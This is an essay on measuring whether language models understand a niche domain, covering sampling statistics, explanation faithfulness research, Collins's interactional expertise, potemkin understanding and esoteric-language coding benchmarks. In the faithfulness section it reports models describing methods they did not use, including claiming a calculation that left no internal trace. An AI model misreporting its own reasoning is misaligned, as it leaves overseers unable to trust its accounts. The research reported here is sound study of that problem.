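The second condition matters because an average can hide alarming mistakes. If a hospital engineer answered nine in ten questions about DICOM perfectly but sometimes said it was a brand of scanner, colleagues would doubt that the engineer understood it. Admitting ignorance can earn any score, depending on the question. "I don't know" might be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1, but it is an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science.

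A tester can set the limit on ridiculous answers by deciding how many questions the system should get through without one. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, the system can give one at most about once in 2,000 questions on average.

### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in a large domain, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out what a tester can conclude from a random sample. The table shows what the tester can say with 95% confidence.

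| Questions asked | True average if the sample average is 0.9 | True rate of ridiculous answers if the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 0.55 | At most 26% |
| 100 | At least 0.81 | At most 3.0% |
| 1,000 | At least 0.88 | At most 0.30% |
| 10,000 | At least 0.89 | At most 0.03% |

The last column comes from a calculation. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate *r*, its chance of giving none in *n* questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2.95%, a system still has a 5% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. A perfect record on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a rate more than 50 times the limit of 0.0005 (0.05%).

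Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that about 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average and about 10,000 to bound the rate of ridiculous answers. If people have to assess the answers at $10 each, assessing 10,000 costs $100,000. The informal test has one question, and by the same formula, a sensible answer to one randomly chosen question rules out only rates of ridiculous answers above 95%.

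In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models could not be said to understand any nontrivial domain, though most did well in narrow ones such as naming capital cities. The models they assessed were much weaker than current ones. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the hardest GPQA questions, far above a pass mark of 70%. But there are only 198 of those questions, so even if they were a random sample and none of the model's wrong answers was ridiculous, the result would rule out only a rate of ridiculous answers above about 1.5%.

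### How one explanation can replace many questions

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose a system answers a multiplication question and also states the procedure it used. If the tester can assume that the system will use this procedure for every multiplication, checking the procedure once shows how well the system would do on all of them. The tester can then use the remaining questions to test the rest of the domain.

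If the procedure covers a share *p* of the domain, then:

overall average = *p* × (procedure's score) + (1 − *p*) × (average on the rest)

Only the average on the rest is uncertain, and multiplying it by 1 − *p* shrinks the uncertainty. Without the procedure, the tester would need between 1/(1 − *p*) and 1/(1 − *p*)² times as many questions to get an equally precise result, depending on which of the two conditions is being tested. The uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. When ridiculous answers are very rare, the upper bound on their rate shrinks almost in proportion to the number of questions, so halving it takes about twice as many.

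Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. The system states its procedure for multiplication and answers 33% of literature questions correctly. Here *p* is 0.5, so each literature question gives as much information as about four questions from the whole domain for estimating the average, and about two for bounding the rate of ridiculous answers. The tester can therefore estimate the average as precisely with 100 literature questions as with about 400 mixed ones. Even if the system's multiplication procedure is perfect, its overall average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.67, which would fail a pass mark of 0.7.

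The value of an explanation depends on how much it covers. A procedure that covers 90% of a domain multiplies the value of the remaining questions by 10 to 100, while one that covers 1% barely changes it. An explanation can also count against a system, because a bad procedure gives ridiculous answers to every question it covers.

For an explanation to count as evidence of understanding, it must be an unambiguous procedure, such as code, an equation or an exact lookup table. Ordinary prose does not qualify, however convincing it sounds. Leyton-Brown and Shoham illustrate this with a conversation with ChatGPT from November 2023. They said that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first, which the information does not settle. ChatGPT answered that B started first because C ended first. When reminded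 that events have duration, it put C first, again with a tidy list of reasons. Neither list contained a method that anyone could apply to another question.

### What would count in an explanation of Brainfuck

Brainfuck suits this approach unusually well because its rules are short and exact. The parts of a typical explanation that don't state the rules would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

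| Part of the explanation | Unambiguous procedure? | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for all eight commands | Yes | What any given program does |
| "The loop `[>++++++++<-]` adds eight times the first cell's number to the second cell" | Yes | What programs that use this loop in the same way do |
| "Brainfuck has no command for multiplication" | No, it is a single fact | Hardly any |
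| "Plan carefully which cell holds which number" | No, it is advice | None |

The rules have to be complete to qualify. If an explanation says only that `-` lowers a cell's number by one, a reader can't tell whether using it on a cell at 0 stores 255, stores −1 or fails. The explanation must also say what `,` stores when there is no input left, which varies between versions of the language. A friendly introduction would probably leave out both details, and a newcomer might find it clearer without them.

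Even complete rules cover only some of what people want from a programmer. They determine what a given program does, but not which program to write to sort a list. If half the questions in the domain are about what a program does and half are requests for a new program, *p* is 0.5, as in the multiplication example. The tester would still have to sample the second half by asking for programs.

Explanations of DICOM contain fewer procedures. A table of the codes used in a file and the information each one marks would count as a procedure, because a reader could use it to look up that (0010,0010) marks the patient's name. The statement that DICOM lets machines from different makers exchange images is true and useful, but it would not count because it does not tell anyone how to answer another question.

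### Does the model use the procedure it states?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume that a system used the procedure it describes. Anthropic's researchers found a simple case where this was false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding.

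Other explanations were more accurate. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes said it had done a calculation that they found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so they could have missed it.

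People do not report their inner workings accurately either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone who explains a remark does not describe their neural activity. It treats an explanation as another output to be judged by its correctness. This is a reasonable reply for testing purposes, because a tester mainly needs the explanation to predict what the model will do next. Carrying the 1 always gives the right sum, so if Claude's hidden method does too, the procedure it states still predicts its answers perfectly.

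Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They might give a model a patient's profile, for example, and ask whether the patient had heart disease and why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient whose profile differed in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

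gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would score one third. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains between 11% and 37%.

This is real evidence in favour of explanations, but most of the benefit did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself, because any sensible explanation of the answer would have provided it. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The other four families showed smaller differences. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the consistent advantage of models' own explanations as a sign of self-knowledge.

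Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle seemed to cover both cases, so anyone who expected the model to follow it would have been wrong about the second.

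More capable models might explain themselves more accurately, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. Each doubling of model size came with a 12-point rise in the success rate. Mayne and colleagues found a clear improvement with size in one family of open models, but no clear trend among commercial ones. The two results are compatible if the gains level off. They must do so eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

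A correct explanation can also fail to lead to a successful action. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose compiler settings to make a program run better, and choose the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains. On the compiler task, the models often chose well but were wrong about why their choices worked, and their success rate exceeded the accuracy of their explanations by 31 percentage points. On the training task, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and the accuracy of their explanations exceeded their success rate by 30 points. The plausible range for this 61-point swing is 33 to 91 points. Two tasks cannot show how common either pattern is, but the training result is a reason for caution when inferring skill from a correct explanation.

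### Does it apply the procedure every time?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also assume that a system reliably applies its procedure to every question the procedure fits, which they call the more optimistic assumption. Models sometimes misapply concepts they have defined correctly, and they can make mistakes even when given the whole procedure. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of simple arithmetic steps to do in order, such as adding the results of two earlier steps. On average, the models got the right final answer 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95.

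Some of the decline had other causes. Long calculations sometimes produced enormous numbers, and many failures were missing or unreadable answers rather than wrong ones. But accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100. Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models or let any model use a calculator, and some of the models were very small. But Kimi-K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, was among those whose accuracy fell by more than 55 points.

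Even a short Brainfuck program can take many steps to run. The program that prints "0" is only 21 characters long, but it contains a loop, so a computer carries out 81 commands to run it. If a model followed the rules one command at a time and got each right 99% of the time, it would complete all 81 without a mistake only about 44% of the time. A good programmer would instead notice that the loop multiplies 6 by 8. A model that took the same shortcut would show a better understanding of the program, even though it would not be using the procedure it had stated.

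When the procedure is code, a tester can check it without either assumption. For example, the tester could ask the chatbot to explain Brainfuck by writing an interpreter (a program that runs Brainfuck programs), then compare the interpreter's output with an established one's on thousands of examples. A match would be strong evidence that the chatbot had stated the rules correctly and completely, though it would not show how reliably the chatbot could follow them on its own.

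## Does the inference that works for people work for language models?

When a hospital engineer explains DICOM clearly and correctly, colleagues expect the engineer to be able to fix a failed transfer too. They are usually right, because few people learn to explain DICOM that well without working with it. People who use the informal test reason the same way about a chatbot. This reasoning has exceptions even among people, and one of them is unusually well documented.

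### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist, began interviewing physicists in 1972 about the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with other sociologists, and he went to nearly all their conferences. He could discuss their physics over lunch, but he says in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

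Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call what he had "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. They call the ability to do the work "contributory expertise".

Collins tested his own interactional expertise. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a specialist in the field answered in writing. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. Nature reported the result in July 2006. According to UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), Collins said the result showed that "outsiders can develop a kind of expertise in a scientific field".

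*Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) quotes some of the questions. One concerned an interferometer, a detector that bounces laser light off distant mirrors. If the end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges, could a radio wave have the same effect on the detector as a gravitational wave? Answering that takes a good grasp of how the detector works, but you can do it in words. *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006) describes the questions as qualitative. A question that required a calculation would presumably have given Collins away.

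In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins repeated the test with eight new questions. This time other people answered as well, and the markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Score from two other social scientists |
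|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists scored Collins almost as highly as they scored their colleagues, and well above astronomers from the same department. The social scientists who did not know the field gave everyone about the same score. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches the earlier experiments, in which lay readers could barely tell good answers from bad ones.

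Collins did get one answer wrong. Asked why anyone would build a detector underground, he said the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground matter more. Collins had missed the change because he was seeing less of the physicists.

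Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a community needs both talk and practice to develop its understanding, but that an individual can pick up that understanding from the talk alone. In similar tests, blind people passed as sighted much more successfully than sighted people passed as blind. Collins attributes this to blind people spending their lives among sighted people's conversation. He and Evans conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, though they accept that this may be wrong. If the conjecture is right, no explanation, however good, can show that a person is able to do the work.

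Collins's answers were still good evidence that he knew the field. It took him years among practitioners to understand the physics well enough, by his own account, to make reasonable technical judgements. An observer who heard him talk and took him for a physicist would have been wrong about his mathematics.

### What Collins says about language models

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues against treating a language model as a perfect interactional expert, even though it can learn to talk about a field from text without practising it. He says people learn expert talk by joining a small group whose members trust one another and are careful about whom they let in, whereas a model learns from the internet, where every opinion is available. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not seem to exist, two were altered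 titles of books by other people, and a fourth had a mistake in its title and the wrong date.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that specialists share much of what they know in conversation before anyone writes it down. Their example is the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential because a long lead slows the electrical pulse. The explanation appeared in writing only later.

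A model trained on the documents of that time could have explained the circuit correctly but left out the one detail a builder needed. A very capable model might have worked that detail out from the physics. But specialists in a niche technology probably pass on many such details by word of mouth, and some of them, like the need to restart the scanner on Monday mornings, don't follow from any general principle.

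Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment with the well-known Monty Hall problem. A car is hidden in one of three boxes, and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the contestant's chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne set the same game "after the apocalypse" and asked whether the contestant should switch. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried said yes. All ten people they asked considered that survivors might prefer the goat, which would give milk or meat when there was no petrol for the car.

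The contrast between the human and model answers is less stark than it looks. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no", because they wanted explanations. Advising the contestant to switch is also correct if the contestant still wants the car. The models did follow the familiar solution without considering the new setting, but the evidence comes from one puzzle.

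Collins and Thorne conclude, much more broadly, that models fail on any new kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing. In 2026, models found mathematical proofs that nobody had written down, which is strong evidence against this conclusion. However, they do accept that computers can contribute to fields with firmly agreed procedures, which may include mathematics. Their argument about unwritten knowledge is stronger.

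### Why a definition is good evidence in people

Collins could talk about the physics but not do it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a different gap, between defining a concept and using it correctly in words. They begin by asking why a few questions are enough to test a person. A teacher can't check a student's view of every possible poem to see whether the student understands what a haiku is, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

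Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible examples and possible definitions of it. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each piece of text in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and *F*ₕ is the set of those they hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, *S*, for which this is true:

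if *f* is in *F*ₕ, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must understand the concept. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, and a tester can show them three poems and ask whether each is a haiku.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | Lines of 4, 4 and 4 |
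|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Human mistake: the middle line has 8 syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Human mistake: any three-line poem counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hypothetical model's mistake | Yes | No | Yes |

The poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a keystone on its own, because only people who understand the concept reject it. The model also rejects it, but then accepts the poem with lines of 4, 4 and 4. In this example, no person would make both judgements. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name. A potemkin is any question about a concept that a model gets wrong after passing the concept's keystone. Here, it is the question about the 4-4-4 poem.

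A keystone designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model if every way the model can misunderstand a concept is also a way that people misunderstand it. Without an assumption like this, a model can pass an exam that would prove a student's understanding and still misunderstand the subject.

A correct definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept if few people who misunderstand it could give one. If most models that misunderstand the concept could also give one, a correct definition is only weak evidence that a model understands it.

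### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and checked whether models could use what they had defined. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct, or 211 out of 224. The models then had three kinds of task:

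- **Classifying:** saying whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems newer than the models' training data, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- **Generating:** writing a new example under set conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

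The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong on concepts it had defined correctly. Classification questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half of them wrong. The researchers therefore doubled the share of wrong answers, which makes a rate of 1 equal to chance:

classification potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
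|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall rate of 0.55 for classifying is double the share of questions the models got wrong, which was about 27%. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of the time on each. The models were therefore right most often on classifying, even though it has the highest rate in the table.

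In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first and third lines of a verse rhyme and so do the second and fourth. When it had to use the scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, though it recognised the mistake when asked about the result. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise that mistake would be very unlikely to make it.

Collins lacked the mathematics and the laboratory skills, but the models failed at tasks that take only language, such as recognising a rhyme or giving an example of a bias. Someone with interactional expertise in the subject should manage these. A good definition was an unreliable guide to how the models would do even on other language tasks.

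The experiment also shows that definitions of concepts like these do little to distinguish one model from another, since all seven models together gave only 13 wrong ones. With so few wrong definitions, the experiment can hardly show whether models use a concept better when they can define it. An observer would need to know that before treating a definition as evidence of capability.

### Models that mark their own answers

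Mancoridis and colleagues wanted a method that did not need experts or a hand-built set of examples, so they had each model mark its own work. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions that depend on the same concept.
3. The model answers each new question. It also writes a slightly wrong answer, in case it approves of everything it sees.
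4. In a separate conversation, the same model judges whether each answer is correct.

If the model understands the concept, then when it marks its own answers it should accept the real ones and reject the deliberately wrong ones. Each failure to do so counts as a potemkin. For example, Claude correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This was right, since the two share great-great-grandparents, but Claude marked it wrong.

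The average potemkin rate for nine models was 0.62 on the doubled scale, meaning about 31% of the verdicts differed from what was expected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects an answer it gave as correct, either the answer or the verdict was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, it has also misunderstood something, but the method doesn't detect this.

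The logic works only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding. Some may come from careless slips or from questions the model worded ambiguously, and some "slightly wrong" answers may have been acceptable. So the true rate of misunderstanding could be lower than 0.62.

A simpler test of consistency gave different results. The researchers asked models for an example or a non-example of one of the 32 concepts, then asked in a separate conversation whether it was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is what random answers would score, the average was 0.22. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, while GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning that it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models apply the same concept in conflicting ways, rather than only holding a consistent but mistaken version of it.

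That seems right for GPT-4o, but the two self-marking tests rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 was among the more consistent models on the simpler test (0.09) but had the highest potemkin rate on the exam questions (0.86). Claude 3.5 was the second least consistent on the simpler test (0.61) but had the lowest potemkin rate (0.36). Some difference is expected because the tests used different material, but the rankings should be more alike if both tests measured the same weakness. One of them may partly measure something else, such as how readily a model finds fault with an answer.

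### Doubts about the results

No group of people took the tests, so the human potemkin rates are unknown. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard and give examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. This is convincing for GPT-4o's missing rhyme but less convincing for some of the other tasks. In one, a majority vote of three psychologists, who may not have agreed, decided whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. Another task was to invent a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Many economics students could define the term and still make a mistake in constructing the game.

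Some generation tasks also tested more than understanding of the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique without using any adjectives. If it wrote a good example that contained one adjective, the failure would be evidence of how well it follows instructions, but not of whether it understands the technique.

It also matters that the researchers graded the definitions themselves. This was reasonable, since some definitions required specialised knowledge. A grader had to know, for example, that a Shakespearean sonnet needs both the right rhyme scheme and the right metre. But if the researchers were lenient, they will have accepted some partial definitions as correct, and the models' later mistakes would be less surprising. Independent graders who did not know the purpose of the study would have removed this doubt.

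A definition may also be too easy a test of understanding, even for people, because students can memorise one. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. They therefore ran a simulation in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. Adding this requirement improved performance on further examples only modestly. But success meant answering ten more questions correctly, which a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would do only about 35% of the time.

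The models classified about 73% of the examples correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They had a partial and unreliable grasp of the concepts, much weaker than their definitions suggested. The word "potemkin" overstates these findings because it suggests a façade with nothing behind it, while under the formal definition one wrong judgement is enough to make a model's understanding potemkin.

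All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are not estimates for the models of late 2026. Newer models do much better on many other tests and have probably improved on these tasks too. Lower rates would make a definition a better guide to what a model can do, but new measurements would be needed to show how much better.

The concepts are also a poor match for a niche technology. Thousands of web pages define a haiku and thousands more give examples, so a model has had plenty of chances to learn both. Working Brainfuck programs are much scarcer than descriptions of the language, so the gap between defining it and using it could well be wider. A correct definition would then be weaker evidence that the model can write a working program.

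## How do models do when they must use a niche technology?

Programming languages are good for testing whether models can use what they can explain, because running a program shows whether its output is correct, whereas psychologists can disagree about whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy. Esoteric languages such as Brainfuck, which programmers invent as jokes or experiments, are especially suitable because so little code has been written in them.

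### Documentation but no tools

Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages. The problems had four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals. One of the researchers had solved most of the problems using only an interpreter and the documentation the models received, so the tasks were feasible.

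| Language | What a program looks like | Projects on GitHub | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that control a tape of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer crosses in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
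| Shakespeare | A play whose characters hold numbers | 11 | 2.5% |

These are the best results from five ways of prompting. In the simplest, the model wrote a program from the documentation. In the most successful, it could revise the program up to five times after seeing the program's actual and expected output. Even then, no model solved a problem in an esoteric language beyond the 20 easiest.

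GPT-5.4 failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs ran but often printed the wrong output. It typically chose a sensible method but made a mistake carrying it out, such as moving Brainfuck's pointer one cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70% to 100% of its programs before running them. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the model had learned the grammar of the first two languages but not of the other three, for which they say less code exists.

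Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Whitespace even though Befunge-98 has fewer projects, so scarcity alone can't explain the difference. Sharma and Chopra's project page also gives a different breakdown of errors, in which most failed Shakespeare programs started running and then crashed. According to the paper, Whitespace ignores visible characters, yet the interpreter rejected programs for containing them. A stray English sentence would probably have ruined a program anyway, because its spaces count as commands.

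Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which is also odd because, according to the paper's appendix, the examples were solutions to problems in the benchmark itself. The Brainfuck examples printed "Hello World", echoed a line and added two integers, yet GPT-5.4 solved only two Brainfuck problems with all three solutions in its prompt. According to another part of the paper, the examples revealed no answers, so either the appendix is wrong or the model failed to copy at least one solution from its prompt.

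Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to the scarcity of code in these languages. They point out that models have solved Olympiad mathematics problems, so difficulty alone should not make them fail almost everything. But Brainfuck has a difficulty that mathematical proofs don't, because the programmer has to remember which of 50 unnamed cells holds the carried digit. Without results from human programmers, the study can't separate the effect of a language being rare from the effect of its being awkward to use.

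Rarity seems to matter less when a language resembles a common one. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that models sometimes did about as well in less common languages as in Python and Java. It suggests that similarity may help, since Lua, for example, looks much like Python. Worked examples also helped more in Pyth, a terse relative of Python. For *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, researchers checked a DeepSeek model's solutions and added the correct ones to later prompts, which raised accuracy in Pyth from 17% to 31%.

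### The same languages with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. Each agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next. It could submit up to three answers to each problem, and saw only how many of the six tests each answer passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

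The table compares the results with scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from popular Python projects.

| Agent | Average over four esoteric languages | Brainfuck | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 15.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 6.3% | 73.0% |
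| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 5.0% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Best minus worst | 88.4 points | 93.8 points | 6.6 points |

These agents have similar scores on SWE-Bench Verified but differ much more on the esoteric languages. The 11.3% reported for Kimi K2.5 may belong to another model, because the appendix lists it as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier release. Even without Kimi, the spread is 75 points. The agents also ran in different software, but moving the two strongest to another program changed their scores by at most two problems out of 80.

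GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its Brainfuck results give an idea of how much a measured ability depends on the set-up.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a program from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write all the Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent without that restriction | 79 |

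The two studies also differed in other ways, such as their instructions, so tools may not account for the whole increase. Still, someone who saw only the first row would conclude that GPT-5.4 could hardly program in Brainfuck. Its score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%.

Claude Opus 4.6's session illustrates how the strongest agents succeeded. It wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers that could be negative or too large for one cell. Its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. The Python code tracked the pointer and stored each number one decimal digit per cell. The resulting 24,500-character Brainfuck program passed every test, and Opus reused the Python code on later problems.

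Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. When they forbade it, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Both agents did nearly as well or only somewhat worse when they wrote their generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python. The ban also took away the agents' command line, so part of the drop may have come from losing its other uses, such as running many tests at once. Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, even though Opus normally began its Whitespace session by writing a generator.

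An agent that writes Python to generate Brainfuck still has to know Brainfuck well, because the generator must contain working Brainfuck for copying a cell, carrying a digit and printing a number. Human programmers also leave such bookkeeping to software. For anyone who needs a program that works, 79 is the better measure. If the question is whether a model can write Brainfuck unaided, it is reasonable to say that the agent isn't really using the language, and 29 is the relevant score.

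Tools did not help every agent. The researchers varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three to unlimited. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as much output as Sonnet, so its success did not come simply from writing more.

### Written advice and working code

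The weaker agents might have failed only because they never thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues turned the strongest agents' methods into two kinds of help. The first was written advice, based on what Opus had done, to write Python that generates Brainfuck, test zeros and negative numbers, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. It also listed the helper functions the agent would need and explained how to store numbers as decimal digits. The second kind added a small library of working code to the advice. For Brainfuck, the library had code for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems.

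| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

*Problems solved out of 80.*

The advice gave Sonnet a good description of a working method, but Sonnet still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. With the library, it solved as many as Opus. The weaker agents usually failed because they forgot unusual inputs, patched the output by hand, or wrote generators that produced faulty code, rather than because they rejected the advice. Haiku could not combine the parts even when it had them.

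The library's effect on Befunge-98 is harder to explain. Sharma and colleagues think the middling agents lacked reusable code for building programs, which fits the Brainfuck results. But the Befunge-98 library contained only a simulator for running programs, which the agents could already do. GPT-5.4 mini still went from solving 15 problems to solving 64 with the library. Perhaps the simulator let it test more programs at once, or it learned the language's exact rules by reading the simulator's code.

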